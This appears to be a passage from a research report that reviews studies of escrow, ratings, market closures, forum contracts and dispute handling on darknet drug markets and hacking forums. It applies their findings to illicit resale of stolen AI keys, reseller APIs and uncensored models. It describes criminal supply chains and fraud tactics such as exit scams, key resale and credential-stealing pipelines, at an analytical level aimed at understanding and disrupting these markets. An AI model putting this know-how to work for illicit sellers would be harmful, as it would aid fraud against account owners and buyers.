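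The effect of escrow on sales is harder to measure because sellers who use it differ from those who do not. New or distrusted sellers may have to use escrow because buyers will not pay them in advance, while established sellers can drop it and keep their customers. Anyone who simply compares the two groups' sales would therefore mistake the popularity of established sellers for an effect of advance payment.

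In a hypothetical market, two sellers have ten listings each. The established seller uses escrow on two listings and sells 30 items per listing with or without it. The newcomer uses escrow on eight listings and sells 8 items per listing with it and 4 without. Across both sellers, listings with escrow sell 12.4 items on average, and listings without it sell 24.8. Escrow therefore appears to halve sales, even though it doubles the newcomer's sales per listing and doesn't change the established seller's.

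The AlphaBay study by Andrei and colleagues shows that the choice of escrow was not random. The study covered 466,714 drug sales from 30,459 listings by 2,566 sellers. About 80 per cent of the listings used escrow, which was the default. Sellers with more repeat customers used it less, but the effect was small. An additional 305 sales to repeat customers went with a fall of one percentage point in the chance of using escrow, and another 100 days on the market went with a fall of about the same size.

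To deal with selection, Andrei and colleagues compared listings with and without escrow by the same seller in the same month, and controlled for the type of drug, the quantity and the seller's record so far. In the example above, this would mean comparing 30 with 30 and 8 with 4, which gives the right answer. In the real data, listings with escrow still had fewer sales. The coefficient implies a little over a fifth fewer sales, which they put at 5.4 fewer items per listing. The average listing sold about 15 items, but a few sold far more.

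Escrow was associated with higher sales once an order was worth more than about $1,100. Such orders were a small share of the total but brought in 44 per cent of the revenue. The published coefficients imply that this threshold was about $340 for a seller with no reviews and about $1,650 for one with a hundred positive reviews and no negative ones. This is close to what the theory predicts, which is that escrow is most useful when a seller has little reputation to lose or a lot of money to gain by cheating. But escrow did not help with large orders of heroin or with large orders from Australia and the United Kingdom.

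Comparing the same seller with and without escrow solves only part of the selection problem. The comparison excludes sellers who always use escrow, who probably include many newcomers, the sellers escrow should help most. The estimate therefore comes only from sellers who could attract some buyers without escrow. Those sellers may also have offered advance payment on products their regular customers already liked and kept escrow for untested ones.

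Buyers may also have moved between listings. Some sellers offered the same item with and without escrow, so a regular customer could choose the listing without it. The escrow listing would then lose a sale, with no change in total sales for the seller or the market. The study is therefore weak evidence that removing escrow would increase trade, or that adding it to a market for AI access would reduce trade.

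### Does escrow reduce trust?

Another explanation, from Andrei and colleagues, is that escrow "crowds out" trust. When a formal safeguard replaces a personal favor, people may stop feeling that they owe each other anything. A buyer who pays in advance shows confidence in the seller, who may respond by taking more care.

In their reviews, buyers wrote more warmly after paying in advance than after using escrow, and they used words such as "trust" slightly more often, by 0.3 percentage points. Higher prices did not seem to explain why escrow listings sold less, because the price difference was only about 34 cents a gram after adjustment and could have been due to chance.

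Andrei and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", and the causation could easily run the other way, because people who already trust a seller are more willing to pay in advance and are also likely to write warmer reviews. Comparing customers of the same seller does not solve this problem, because some are old customers and others are new. A better test would be to see whether the same pairs of buyers and sellers grew less friendly after a market suddenly required escrow for everyone.

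### Regular customers

The theory depends on repeat business, which is common in the drug trade. Holtkamp and colleagues could follow buyers by pseudonym in the Silk Road 3.1 data, and found that 57 per cent of sales were to someone who had bought from the same seller before. Andrei and colleagues estimated the share on AlphaBay at 15 to 34 per cent, but this figure is less reliable because they had to infer repeat purchases from buyers' written feedback.

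Duxbury and Haynie (2021), in *Network embeddedness in illegal online markets*, studied how these relationships affect prices. They reconstructed the network of 16,847 drug sales among 7,196 people on one market over 14 months. Besides repeat purchases, they measured how often two buyers had both bought from the same two sellers. If Ann and Bob both buy from one seller, and Ann sees in the public sales history that Bob has also bought from another, she has some reason to think that second seller is reliable, even if nobody has recommended them.

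Prices rose as both kinds of connection increased, but only up to a point, after which prices and sellers' monthly revenue fell. The rise is consistent with buyers paying more for lower risk. The fall may mean that well-connected buyers know more about the alternatives and can bargain, or that sellers give loyal customers discounts, but price data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

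Holtkamp and colleagues found no significant difference between the prices that new and returning customers paid. The two results are compatible, because an average can hide a rise followed by a fall. Holtkamp and colleagues also cite studies in which ratings helped sellers attract first-time buyers but stopped mattering once a buyer and seller had dealt with each other. If so, buyers use ratings mainly to find a seller and then rely on their own experience.

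This may apply to some AI goods better than others. Drug users run out and buy more, which gives sellers a steady reason to please them. Customers of a reseller API also run out of credit, so their relationship with the seller could develop similarly. Someone who has downloaded an uncensored model has no need to buy it again, so its seller would depend on new customers, and therefore on public reputation, much more than a drug dealer does.

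### A market without ratings or escrow

Some buyers and sellers trade without escrow or seller scores. Bancroft, Squirrell and colleagues (2019), in *Producing trust among illicit actors*, spent five months in 2017 observing a forum where people discussed and sold psychedelic drugs. They call it PsychForum to protect its members. Buyers paid sellers directly and in advance, and the site kept no scores for sellers, yet it had outlasted many markets with more elaborate systems.

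Joining the forum was slow and tiresome. New members had to write 50 posts in a beginners' area before they could enter the main forum, and everyone had to encrypt private messages by hand. Administrators sometimes closed registration altogether. These rules were partly a defence against the police, but they also made a new identity harder to establish, in line with Friedman and Resnick's theory. Newcomers had to put in time instead of paying a cash deposit.

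Administrators examined sellers more closely than buyers. Sellers applying to join needed most of a year's experience and many reviews on other markets. Members then wrote detailed accounts of what they had bought, and administrators publicly named sellers who had cheated people, sent poor-quality drugs or disappeared. A seller without enough history could get in if an established seller vouched for them and agreed to cover any losses they caused. This guarantee is much stronger evidence than the free "vouch copies" common on hacking forums, because the person vouching risks their own money.

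Members cited the risk of an exit scam as a reason to avoid escrow. One had lost money or access three times when other markets closed or their operators ran off.

A drug seller could send 99 parcels and keep the money for the hundredth without sending it, and nobody could prove that the post or the police had not taken the missing parcel. Reputation does little to prevent this kind of cheating, because the seller hardly risks losing business. A reseller who sends a small share of API requests to a cheaper model takes a similarly small risk.

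Although PsychForum claimed to do without ratings, its administrators relied on sellers' records from the large markets to decide whom to admit, and they complained that this became harder as those markets shut down. The study has no sales figures or fraud rate, and it covers a forum that had survived. It shows that a small group with shared interests can trade without ratings or escrow, but not how often such groups succeed. PsychForum's members cared about psychedelics and one another's safety, and people looking for cheap access to Claude may have much less in common.

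### What the records leave out

Ratings are nearly always good, which is a problem for every study based on them. About nine in ten ratings on Silk Road 3.1 had five stars. Satisfied customers are only part of the reason. According to Taylor, AlphaBay let sellers remove negative ratings but not positive ones. Sellers can also write their own feedback, or refuse a refund to a buyer who complains in public. Members of PsychForum told one another that ratings on the big markets were easy to manipulate.

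Fake feedback can distort the estimates in either direction. If honest and dishonest sellers fake it equally, ratings become less informative, and researchers will probably underestimate what a truly good record is worth. If sellers of expensive goods fake more feedback because each extra sale earns them more, ratings and prices will be correlated even when buyers ignore the ratings. None of these studies could separate real feedback from fake. Where nearly all ratings are the same, their effect is also hard to estimate.

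The lack of data on failed trades is a more serious gap. Holtkamp and colleagues saw only completed sales, and Taylor dropped almost 40,000 listings that had no sales or feedback. Neither study would include a buyer who became suspicious of a seller and left, or a banned seller whose page disappeared before anyone copied it. The records therefore overrepresent sellers who won people's trust. They can show which sellers charged more or sold more, but not the share of buyers who were cheated, which matters most for estimating how many people get a working product.

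The goods also differ in whether they can change after the buyer reviews them. A drug buyer writes a review after using the product, when the buyer knows roughly how strong it was and the seller can no longer change it. The buyer of a stolen account may leave a five-star review on the first day and lose access three days later. A reseller can provide the advertised model for a month, collect good reviews, and then switch to a cheaper one. Ratings on a market for AI access would therefore be less reliable than drug ratings, even if they were all honest, unless buyers could revise them later and did so.

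## What happens to trust when a market closes

Sellers with good ratings also tend to have good drugs, so it is hard to tell from ordinary sales records whether the ratings themselves raise prices. A market closure erases the ratings at once while the seller and the drugs stay the same. Researchers can therefore treat it as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes conditions for some people and not others. But a closure changes more than ratings, since buyers' money often disappears with the site, which damages confidence in escrow, and some customers move to private deals.

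### Sellers who lost their ratings

In 2014 and 2015, two cryptomarkets, Agora and Evolution, held more than 90 per cent of the trade. In March 2015, Evolution's administrators blocked withdrawals, took the site offline and kept about $34 million of their users' money. Hardly anyone expected this, because Evolution was the largest market and known for its stability. Sellers who wanted to continue on a large market had to open a new account on Agora and start without ratings.

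Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, followed sellers who moved to another market. They identified each seller by their PGP key, the public code that buyers use to encrypt messages to that seller. They then compared the price of the same item, such as ten grams of cannabis from one seller, before and after the move. They used other sellers' prices to track changes across the market.

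The relocated sellers' prices fell gradually. They were up to 9 per cent lower after seven to nine weeks and recovered after 12 to 13. A new seller on Agora took about 100 days to build a high rating, so prices and ratings recovered at about the same time. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimated that lower prices cost each seller $2,900 over 12 weeks assuming one review per sale, or $4,800 using their own estimate of sales.

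They also used the closure to estimate how much ratings affect prices. The move lowered both ratings and prices by about 9 per cent, which implies that a 1 per cent lower rating reduces the price by about 1 per cent. When they ignored the closure and compared prices with ratings in the same data, they found almost no effect, possibly because buyers who pay more also expect more and leave harsher reviews, which would hide the benefit of a good rating. Studies that rely on such comparisons may therefore underestimate the value of a good reputation.

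However, the estimate is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about zero to twice the reported effect, and the results for individual drugs are not statistically significant. The timing is also odd, because ratings fell at once and then began to recover, but the drop in prices kept growing for about two months. Sellers may have needed time to learn that customers would not pay the old prices, but something other than ratings may also have lowered prices.

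For example, the sellers may have cut prices to attract customers on an unfamiliar site, or to raise cash after losing money on Evolution. Eschenbaum and Liebert reply that sales would have sped up if discounts were quickly winning customers, and sales did not speed up. Business may even have slowed. In their data, the sellers' new reviews fell from about 40 a week before the closure to about 19 a week in the ten weeks after it. If the drop reflects lost sales, the sellers lost more revenue than estimated, because the estimates count only the lower prices.

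Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers visibly moved to Agora, and most of those who did had high ratings. The others may have retired, chosen a smaller market, or returned under a new name and key. The study therefore mainly shows what happened to reputable sellers who kept a recognisable identity.

### Does a reputation move with the seller?

Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, studied more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages from three markets over three years. They found that the sellers who kept their identities when they moved between markets were mostly successful ones, and that these sellers did better than newcomers.

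Prices fell after Evolution closed, but sellers who moved to another market could still do better than new ones. Eschenbaum and Liebert compared sellers with their own past, while Norbutas and colleagues compared them with people who were just starting.

PGP keys help sellers keep their reputations when they move to another market. Anyone can copy a seller's public key, but only someone with the matching private key can read the messages that buyers encrypt with it. Buyers could also search for a seller's name or key on Grams, a search engine for cryptomarkets, to find the seller's accounts on other sites. But the sellers who moved were already more successful, so some of their advantage may have come from better drugs or service.

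If reputations survive a closure, sellers have a reason to stay honest even on a market that may close within a year, because their careers can last much longer than any one site.

### When the police ran the market

In July 2017, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the leading market, without announcing it, and many users assumed that the operators had run off with the money. Meanwhile, Dutch police had secretly taken over another market, Hansa, which they ran for 27 days before closing it on 20 July. They turned off encryption for private messages. According to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), Europol said that the police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

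*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines Reddit comments about these events. After AlphaBay disappeared, commenters recommended Hansa more than any other market. They particularly liked its "multisig" payments, which need approval from more than one party, because they thought these would protect them from an exit scam, but the payments did not protect them from an operator who wanted their addresses. Once the police revealed the operation, some commenters suspected that the next popular market was also a trap.

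To see what sellers did, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined 220 who joined the forum of a rival, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay, 8 per cent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2 per cent on Hansa alone. The other 40 per cent had no traceable history. (The study's text gives 40 per cent for AlphaBay, but only the figures here fit its count of 131 traced sellers.)

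Two-thirds of the traced sellers kept both their name and their key. But after Hansa closed, sellers without a history kept arriving, while the number of recognisable Hansa sellers stopped growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these apparent newcomers were established sellers who had abandoned their old identities. The key a seller used to prove a good record could also have linked that seller to evidence held by the police.

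This is plausible but hard to confirm. A few sellers gave themselves away, for instance by reusing an email address, but others may really have been new. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have turned up in any case.

If established sellers did start over, the operation also made it harder for buyers to recognise cheats. A seller with no history may be a cheat hiding a bad record, but after Hansa they could also be an honest seller with a reason to hide a good one.

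### Lost confidence in escrow

Two closures in 2025 show how quickly buyers can lose faith in a market's operator. In June, police shut down Archetyp, which had about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users (Riehle, 2025, *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down*). Many of them moved to Abacus, where monthly sales then reached a record $6.3 million (TRM Labs, *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*).

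In late June, Abacus users began reporting that they could not withdraw their money. The administrator blamed the crowd of new users and an attack on the site. TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency tracing, found that deposits fell from an average of $230,000 a day to $13,000, and from 1,400 deposits a day to 100. The average deposit shrank only from about $164 to $130, so most of the decline came from people who stopped depositing altogether. The site went offline in early July, probably in an exit scam, though TRM Labs could not rule out that police had secretly seized it.

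Lost confidence in the operator explains this collapse much better than seller ratings do, because Abacus's sellers still had their ratings when the trouble began. But technical faults may have stopped some deposits, and the later figures may include days when the site was already down. The figures also cover only Bitcoin, while most sales on such markets probably use Monero, which is harder to trace.

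Archetyp's closure may be part of why Abacus closed. The customers who moved to Abacus gave its operators more to steal and made the market a more obvious target for the police, so the operators had less reason to count on future fees. By closing one market, the police can make it more tempting for the next market's operators to rob their customers.

TRM Labs noted that several operators who left at the height of their success had not been caught. But leaving early does not guarantee safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* describes Empire Market's closure as a suspected exit scam, and Paganini's *US Sentences Empire Market Co-Creator Over $430 Million Criminal Marketplace* (2026) reports that a co-creator of the market received a 40-year prison sentence.

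Earlier closures did not keep buyers away for long. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined 24 unexpected closures using data from Chainalysis, another tracing company, which also employed some of the researchers. Total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, and within about three days in half the cases. About 66 per cent of the users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

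These users had a median trading volume about ten times that of users who did not move, so a closure can drive away many occasional customers without much effect on total sales. The quick recovery may mean only that people accepted occasional theft as a risk of buying drugs online, not that they trusted the next operator.

Some Reddit users showed this caution after the 2017 closures. About 85 per cent of commenters who stated a plan said they would keep trading, but some planned to make only small purchases, directly from sellers they already trusted. The true share who continued was probably lower, since people who had quit had less reason to post.

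### Moving to private channels

Direct deals were already common. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (Nadini, Bracci and colleagues, 2021) looked at Bitcoin payments between users of 40 markets and found 137,667 pairs who paid each other persistently. Across the 33 market closures it examined, payments between casual pairs fell sharply, while payments between persistent pairs hardly changed. Before a closure, the casual pairs had exchanged ten times as much money in total as the persistent pairs, but within a few weeks of it the persistent pairs were exchanging more.

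This suggests that established partners can manage without a market's ratings or escrow. However, Nadini and colleagues could not tell whether a payment was for drugs, a loan or something else. They also selected these pairs for their persistence, so it is not very surprising that the pairs persisted after a closure. The result is evidence that private trade can survive a closure, but it is a weaker guide to how much of it does.

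More recent reports describe the same movement but do not count the people involved. TRM Labs says that police pressure has pushed drug customers toward Telegram and sellers' own shops. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) cites similar findings by the security company Rapid7 on fraud goods. One shop that Rapid7 monitors sends emails from hacked accounts to show that it has access to them, so its customers need not rely entirely on its reputation.

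Leaving the large markets does not necessarily protect traders from arrest. Zorz (2026) reports in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* that police in 14 countries made the arrests in an operation that ended in October 2026. TRM Labs argues that arresting a seller is often more disruptive than closing a market, because the seller then disappears from every site at once.

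### What this implies for AI sellers

These studies followed drug sellers and their customers, so applying them to AI goods requires inference. Losing ratings should matter less to most AI sellers because, judging by the criminal chatbot listings, few have much of a record to lose. A reputable drug seller who moved from Evolution needed about three months to recover, while an AI reseller can open a new website under a new brand and lose little except its regular customers. Closing the old site therefore does little to punish the reseller, and the risk of a ruined name does little to deter fraud.

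An honest reseller would normally want to tell its customers about its new site, so a brand with no known history deserves some suspicion. But a reseller that fears the police or a lawsuit may hide its history even if it has never cheated anyone.

An AI seller may also be unable to use a reputation from another trade. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on legal freelance work, which found that ratings from another platform may help only if the jobs match and the worker has no ratings on the new platform. If criminal buyers think similarly, a record of selling stolen streaming accounts might help someone sell ChatGPT accounts, but a record of selling cannabis probably would not.

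Many AI resellers do not use escrow, but prepaid credit creates a similar risk. If a provider shuts down many of a reseller's accounts, the reseller has less future business to protect and more reason to disappear with its customers' balances. Customers who hear about the shutdowns may stop adding credit, as Abacus users stopped making deposits, and this could ruin a reseller that had meant to stay in business.

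If a forum or public channel closes, new and occasional customers will probably have the most trouble finding another seller. Thieves who supply keys in bulk already know their resellers and can carry on privately. The number of customers could therefore fall much more than the amount of stolen access being used, and researchers would find the remaining trade harder to see. Closures should have little effect on people who have already downloaded an uncensored model.

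Making purchases fail may damage a market more than attacking sellers' reputations. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 392 people in an artificial market. Three sellers and four buyers in each group traded for 20 rounds, and sellers could lie about what they were offering. In one version, each purchase had a 20 per cent chance of never arriving, and the buyer could not tell whether the seller was to blame. The total gains from trade fell by 70 per cent. In another version, each rating had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, which had no detectable effect.

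Buyers often returned to the seller they had used in the previous round, so they may have relied more on experience than on ratings. Relying on experience is easier in a group of seven than in a market with thousands of strangers, and most of the ratings were still accurate. The experiment therefore does not show that ratings are useless to someone choosing a seller for the first time.

An AI provider that quickly blocks stolen keys creates much the same problem as the missing deliveries, because the customer cannot tell whether the seller cheated or the provider blocked the key. In the experiment, missing deliveries also raised the largest seller's share of the market from 41 to 59 per cent, partly because sellers with two sales in a round rarely lost both. A reseller with hundreds of keys has a similar advantage over someone selling single accounts. Faster blocking could therefore reduce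 the trade while leaving a larger share of it with a few large resellers.

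## Evidence from markets for stolen credentials and hacking services

Stolen passwords and hacking tools are digital and easy to copy, so they resemble AI goods more closely than drugs do. But the records of these trades are less complete than those of drug sales, because much of the trading happens on forums, where members advertise publicly but agree terms in private.

### Dealing with people you know

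Criminals sometimes steal and publish one another's forum databases, including private messages. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of underground forums*, used data from six forums to map the connections between members. Lusthaus (2025) reports in *The Cybercrime Industry* that a significant number of the replies to advertisements came from people the seller already knew. An advertisement may therefore serve partly as a notice to regular customers, and a busy sales thread does not prove that strangers trust the seller. The data did not include completed trades, so they do not show how many of these conversations ended in a sale.

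Lusthaus interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries and heard much the same. One former criminal preferred to ask existing partners for recommendations and treated forums as "a sort of last resort" because of the rippers. The former criminals had all retired or been in prison, and many of the interviews date from the 2010s, so the interviews are better evidence of how people choose partners than of how common fraud is today.

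Some forums try to make personal recommendations a requirement. Darkode, an invitation-only forum that the FBI dismantled in 2015, asked applicants to introduce themselves and let members comment before an account became permanent. In *Darkode*, Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017) examined 344 of these applications from a leaked database. Over 90 per cent named the member who had invited the applicant, and about 95 per cent of those with a known outcome succeeded. The forum did most of its screening before anyone applied, since four administrators had issued 38 per cent of the invitations.

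Closed forums like this are hard to study without a leak. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years copying one Russian-English forum, discreetly enough to avoid a ban, and collected about 1.3 million posts written between 2005 and 2025.

### A forum that made contracts compulsory

The best record of individual trades comes from Hack Forums, a large and fairly open English-language forum. Its administrators introduced a contract system in June 2018 after many complaints about fraud, and from March 2019 they threatened to close the account of anyone who traded without it. In *Turning Up the Dial*, Vu, Hughes and colleagues analysed all 188,236 contracts that members created up to June 2020.

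To make a contract, one member lists what each side will provide, and the other has 72 hours to accept. When both have done their part, they mark the contract complete and can rate each other. Either side can open a dispute, which makes the terms public. The forum does not hold the money, so the contract protects a buyer only by leaving a record that could damage the seller's reputation.

Members completed 43 per cent of the contracts and disputed 1 per cent. Another 40 per cent were marked "incomplete", and most of the rest were cancelled or expired. Not every incomplete contract was a fraud, because some members may have changed their minds and others may have finished the deal without marking it. The dispute rate may also understate fraud, since a victim who has lost $20 may not bother to open a dispute.

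When contracts became compulsory, members created 172 per cent more of them per month but completed only 73 per cent more. Much of this increase was probably existing trade that members now had to record. Disputes fell from 2 or 3 per cent of contracts in the preceding months to about 1 per cent. Members may have become more honest, or the rule may have added many small, safe deals to the total.

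Of the new members who accepted their first contract in the year after the rule took effect, 98 per cent belonged to a group that typically accepted just one. The other 2 per cent, 122 people, typically accepted 49. Newcomers often built a reputation through small currency exchanges, such as Bitcoin for PayPal credit. These exchanges show that a member will hand over money when it is due, but they show little about whether the stolen logins that member sells will work.

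The contracts also show that advertised prices can differ greatly from real ones. Vu and colleagues checked 163 contracts with a stated value above $1,000, using members' messages and, where possible, Bitcoin payment records. They confirmed the stated value of half and found a different value, usually a lower one, for another 43 per cent. One seller advertised a service for $1,000 and received $200. However, only 12 per cent of contracts were public, and the private ones may have involved larger sums or more incriminating goods.

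### Middlemen, deposits and guarantee markets

Lusthaus found that the administrators and trusted members who act as middlemen on forums often charge 3 to 5 per cent for escrow. One of his interviewees recommended using a middleman for large deals, such as buying a $30,000 database of stolen card details.

Interviewees thought these middlemen rarely stole, and one compared such a theft to a "nuclear explosion". Lusthaus observes that forum escrow seems more reliable than escrow on drug markets, where exit scams are fairly common.

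Part of the reason may be that the middleman holds buyers' money for less time when goods are delivered digitally, which makes theft less tempting. Suppose a middleman charges 5 per cent and handles $1,000 of trade a day, earning $50 a day. If buyers confirm delivery within a day, the middleman holds about $1,000 at any time, equal to 20 days of fees. If the goods travel by post and buyers take two weeks to confirm, the middleman holds $14,000, equal to 280 days of fees.

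Buyers of AI access could easily lose this advantage. A buyer who worries that a key will stop working would want the middleman to hold the payment for a month. The middleman would then be holding $30,000, equal to 600 days of fees. Longer escrow gives buyers more protection from the seller but increases the risk that the middleman will keep their money.

A seller's deposit protects buyers without delaying payment to the seller. On most forums, a member's rank depends partly on how much money they can provide to cover incidents, according to the security company Trend Micro. But the same deposit has to cover every customer. If a seller with a $1,000 deposit takes $100 each from 50 people and disappears, the deposit can fully repay only ten of them.

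In a guarantee market, the operator runs a network of Telegram groups, takes deposits from merchants, and holds customers' payments in escrow until a deal is done. The largest, the Chinese-language Huione Guarantee, mainly served money launderers and online fraud gangs. Elliptic, which sells cryptocurrency tracing, estimated that Huione Guarantee had handled more than $27 billion by May 2025, when Telegram removed its channels and it closed. This figure includes money that merchants were laundering for others, so it is much larger than the merchants' earnings. Part of the trade moved to a similar market, Tudou Guarantee, which stopped dealing through its public Telegram groups in January 2026.

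Telegram itself gives customers very little protection, but strangers will evidently risk large sums there if they trust whoever holds the deposits. An AI reseller with no reputation could in principle offer customers the same protection by paying a deposit. However, the market's operator depends on Telegram, which can shut the whole market down without warning.

### What happens when a deal goes wrong

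Forums also settle disputes. Lusthaus describes independent arbitrators who work across several Russian-language forums. Each side posts chat logs as evidence, and a malware seller may let the arbitrator test the product. On English-language forums, the administrators usually decide.

*Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks* (Dupont and Lusthaus, 2021) examined how well this worked on Darkode. It covered all 160 disputes in the leaked copy of the forum's "scammers" section, which spans about four years. At least 57 per cent of the complaints were against sellers and only 7.5 per cent against buyers. The most common complaint, in 35 cases, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. Another 23 concerned faulty or incomplete products.

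In 12 cases, the complaint was that a seller was distributing someone else's product without permission or charging for something that was free elsewhere. One member had sold a $20 account on another forum and told the buyer about some useful scripts there. Ten hours later, the buyer was selling the code on Darkode. Even Darkode's small, carefully chosen membership did not prevent this kind of resale, which is the problem that theory predicts for jailbreaks.

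The median loss was $300 and the most common was $100, which are small sums for such a notorious forum. Lusthaus thinks the most likely reason is that even leading forums have few big earners. Senior members may also have been better at avoiding bad deals, or victims may have been reluctant to accuse them.

Only 23 per cent of the disputes had a clear outcome. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5 per cent of cases, ordered repayment in 9.4 per cent, and suspended the accused in about 1 per cent. Some of the other disputes may have ended in a private settlement, and some were only meant as warnings. Bans were fairly easy to evade, although members often worked out who was behind a new name. One person attracted six complaints under five linked identities.

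Dupont and Lusthaus consider 160 disputes a lot for a forum with 348 member profiles, over a quarter of whom had complained about somebody. But it is impossible to calculate a fraud rate without knowing how many trades members made. If they made 1,600, one in ten led to a public complaint, but if they made 16,000, one in a hundred did. Members could also complain privately, and the leak does not include those messages.

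Disputes over AI access would be harder to arbitrate than disputes over malware. An arbitrator can confirm that a key no longer works, but probably can't tell whether that is because the seller sold it twice, the buyer used it carelessly, or the victim noticed the bill. Darkode had similar trouble with sellers who disappeared. One complaint came to nothing after two members said that the police had arrested the seller.

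### Specialists and large sellers

Specialisation lets people commit crimes they could not carry out alone. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe the underground economy as a loose federation of specialists whose goods and services other criminals combine into new schemes. For example, a fraudster might buy malware from one person and a list of email addresses from another.

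In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) divided common money-making crimes into 13 components and looked for each one among 44,060 listings for digital and miscellaneous goods on eight cryptomarkets between 2011 and 2017. They estimated revenue by counting each piece of feedback as one sale at that day's price.

They expected cryptomarkets to suit standard goods, for which one supplier is as good as another. Anything custom-made requires discussion, and often trust, so criminals would make it themselves or order it privately.

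Ten of the 13 components were on sale, but almost all the trade was in "cash-out" goods, which help criminals turn a theft into money. These goods, which included stolen card details, bank logins and money-laundering services, brought in $7.9 million. The other nine components together earned about $600,000 in six years. The markets offered plenty of cheap, ordinary tools, with a median asking price of about $5 for malware, but few more advanced ones.

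The researchers found no listings for three components: malicious JavaScript, customer support, and web injects, which alter what a victim sees on a bank's website. Web injects have to match a particular bank's pages, and customer support means dealing with victims day after day, so neither is a simple one-off purchase. Similarly, sellers offered phone lines for telephone fraud, but not people who could talk a victim into a scam. A beginner could therefore buy many of the parts needed for a crime and still be unable to commit it.

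This is good evidence about what was for sale on these eight markets, but weaker evidence about how individual sellers specialise. In nine of the ten categories, the median seller had a single listing, and could be a specialist or someone who tried selling one thing and gave up. The study also missed private deals, most forum trade, and services sold by subscription.

The evidence that a few sellers dominate is much stronger, because it comes from several kinds of record. One is the rating system of a very large hacking forum. *The ecology of trust among hackers* (Dupont, Côté and colleagues, 2016) analysed 449,478 of the forum's ratings, given to 29,985 people over 27 months.

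| Record | Most active group | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Crime components on eight cryptomarkets (van Wegberg and colleagues) | Just under 10 per cent of sellers | 80 per cent of revenue |
| Hack Forums contracts (Vu and colleagues) | About 5 per cent of users | Over 70 per cent of contracts |
| Estimated value of public Hack Forums contracts (Vu and colleagues) | 10 per cent of users | Over 70 per cent of value |
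| Ratings on a hacking forum (Dupont and colleagues) | 2.4 per cent of members | 75 per cent of ratings |

When sales are concentrated among a few honest sellers, test purchases from whoever happens to be advertising can make a market look much less reliable than it is for its regular customers. Suppose a market has 100 sellers, and ten large, honest ones make 80 per cent of the sales. The other 90 share the rest equally, and half of them are rippers. A researcher who bought once from every seller would lose money 45 times, but only 10 per cent of all purchases in the market would go to rippers.

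Judging the market by the ratings of its biggest sellers could lead to the opposite error, overestimating how well buyers do. Those ratings come from people who found these sellers, and a newcomer who does not know whom to trust may do much worse.

### From theft to customer

Stealing a login for a video-streaming service can involve several of these specialists. One writes and sells a program that steals passwords. A buyer then has to get the program onto people's computers, perhaps by buying a list of email addresses or access to machines that another criminal has already infected.

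The program collects whatever passwords it finds, so the thief ends up with a mix of shopping, email, bank and streaming logins, many of which may be old or useless. The thief, or a buyer who takes the whole collection at a discount, then has to sort them and find out which still work. Van Wegberg and colleagues did not count checking logins as a separate component, so their data cannot show how many people made a business of it.

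A retailer then divides the stock into small packs. On the eight cryptomarkets, sellers typically offered two to ten Netflix or Spotify accounts per listing. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that one person might want ten because stolen accounts are unreliable and soon stop working. The pack is a crude guarantee because the customer gets the replacements in advance and doesn't have to rely on the seller to provide them later.

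At the end of this chain, the thief, the checker and the retailer may all still have the password. Unlike a drug wholesaler, who no longer has the drugs after selling them, anyone who has handled a login can sell it again or use it until the owner notices. Even an honest retailer cannot promise that a customer will be the only user, and may get a bad rating for something a supplier did. Retailers therefore have good reason to stay with suppliers who have been reliable, which helps explain why much of the wholesale trade is private.

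Researchers rarely see one item pass through all these hands. Tracing such links manually is slow, so Bhalerao, Aliapoulios and colleagues wrote software to look for them in forum data (*Mapping the Underground*).

### Which findings apply to model access

The most useful comparison for a stolen ChatGPT or Claude login is a stolen streaming account, because the buyer wants to use the service. A stolen bank card, by contrast, is worth little to someone who cannot turn it into cash or goods without being caught, which explains why cash-out goods dominated the cryptomarket figures. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in the trade in stolen AI access. A person who wants a model to write fraudulent emails can start as soon as the login works, although they still need a way to collect money from the victims.

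Stolen cards and AI keys also differ in how many people can share them. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that the first person to use a stolen card will probably alert the card company, leaving later buyers with nothing. Several people may be able to share an AI key for a while. Selling the same key repeatedly therefore defrauds some customers but can still give others access, so the number of stolen keys is a poor guide to the number of users.

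Large sellers will probably dominate the illicit AI trade too, because they dominate markets for very different goods. Regular partners will probably also deal privately, since private dealing depends more on trust and repeat business than on the product.

Cryptomarket records probably omit much of the trade in AI access. Van Wegberg and colleagues warn that these markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and to services that need a good search function. Hosted criminal models and reseller APIs are usually sold as subscriptions or prepaid credit, so the small number of criminal chatbots on cryptomarkets is weak evidence that few people pay for them.

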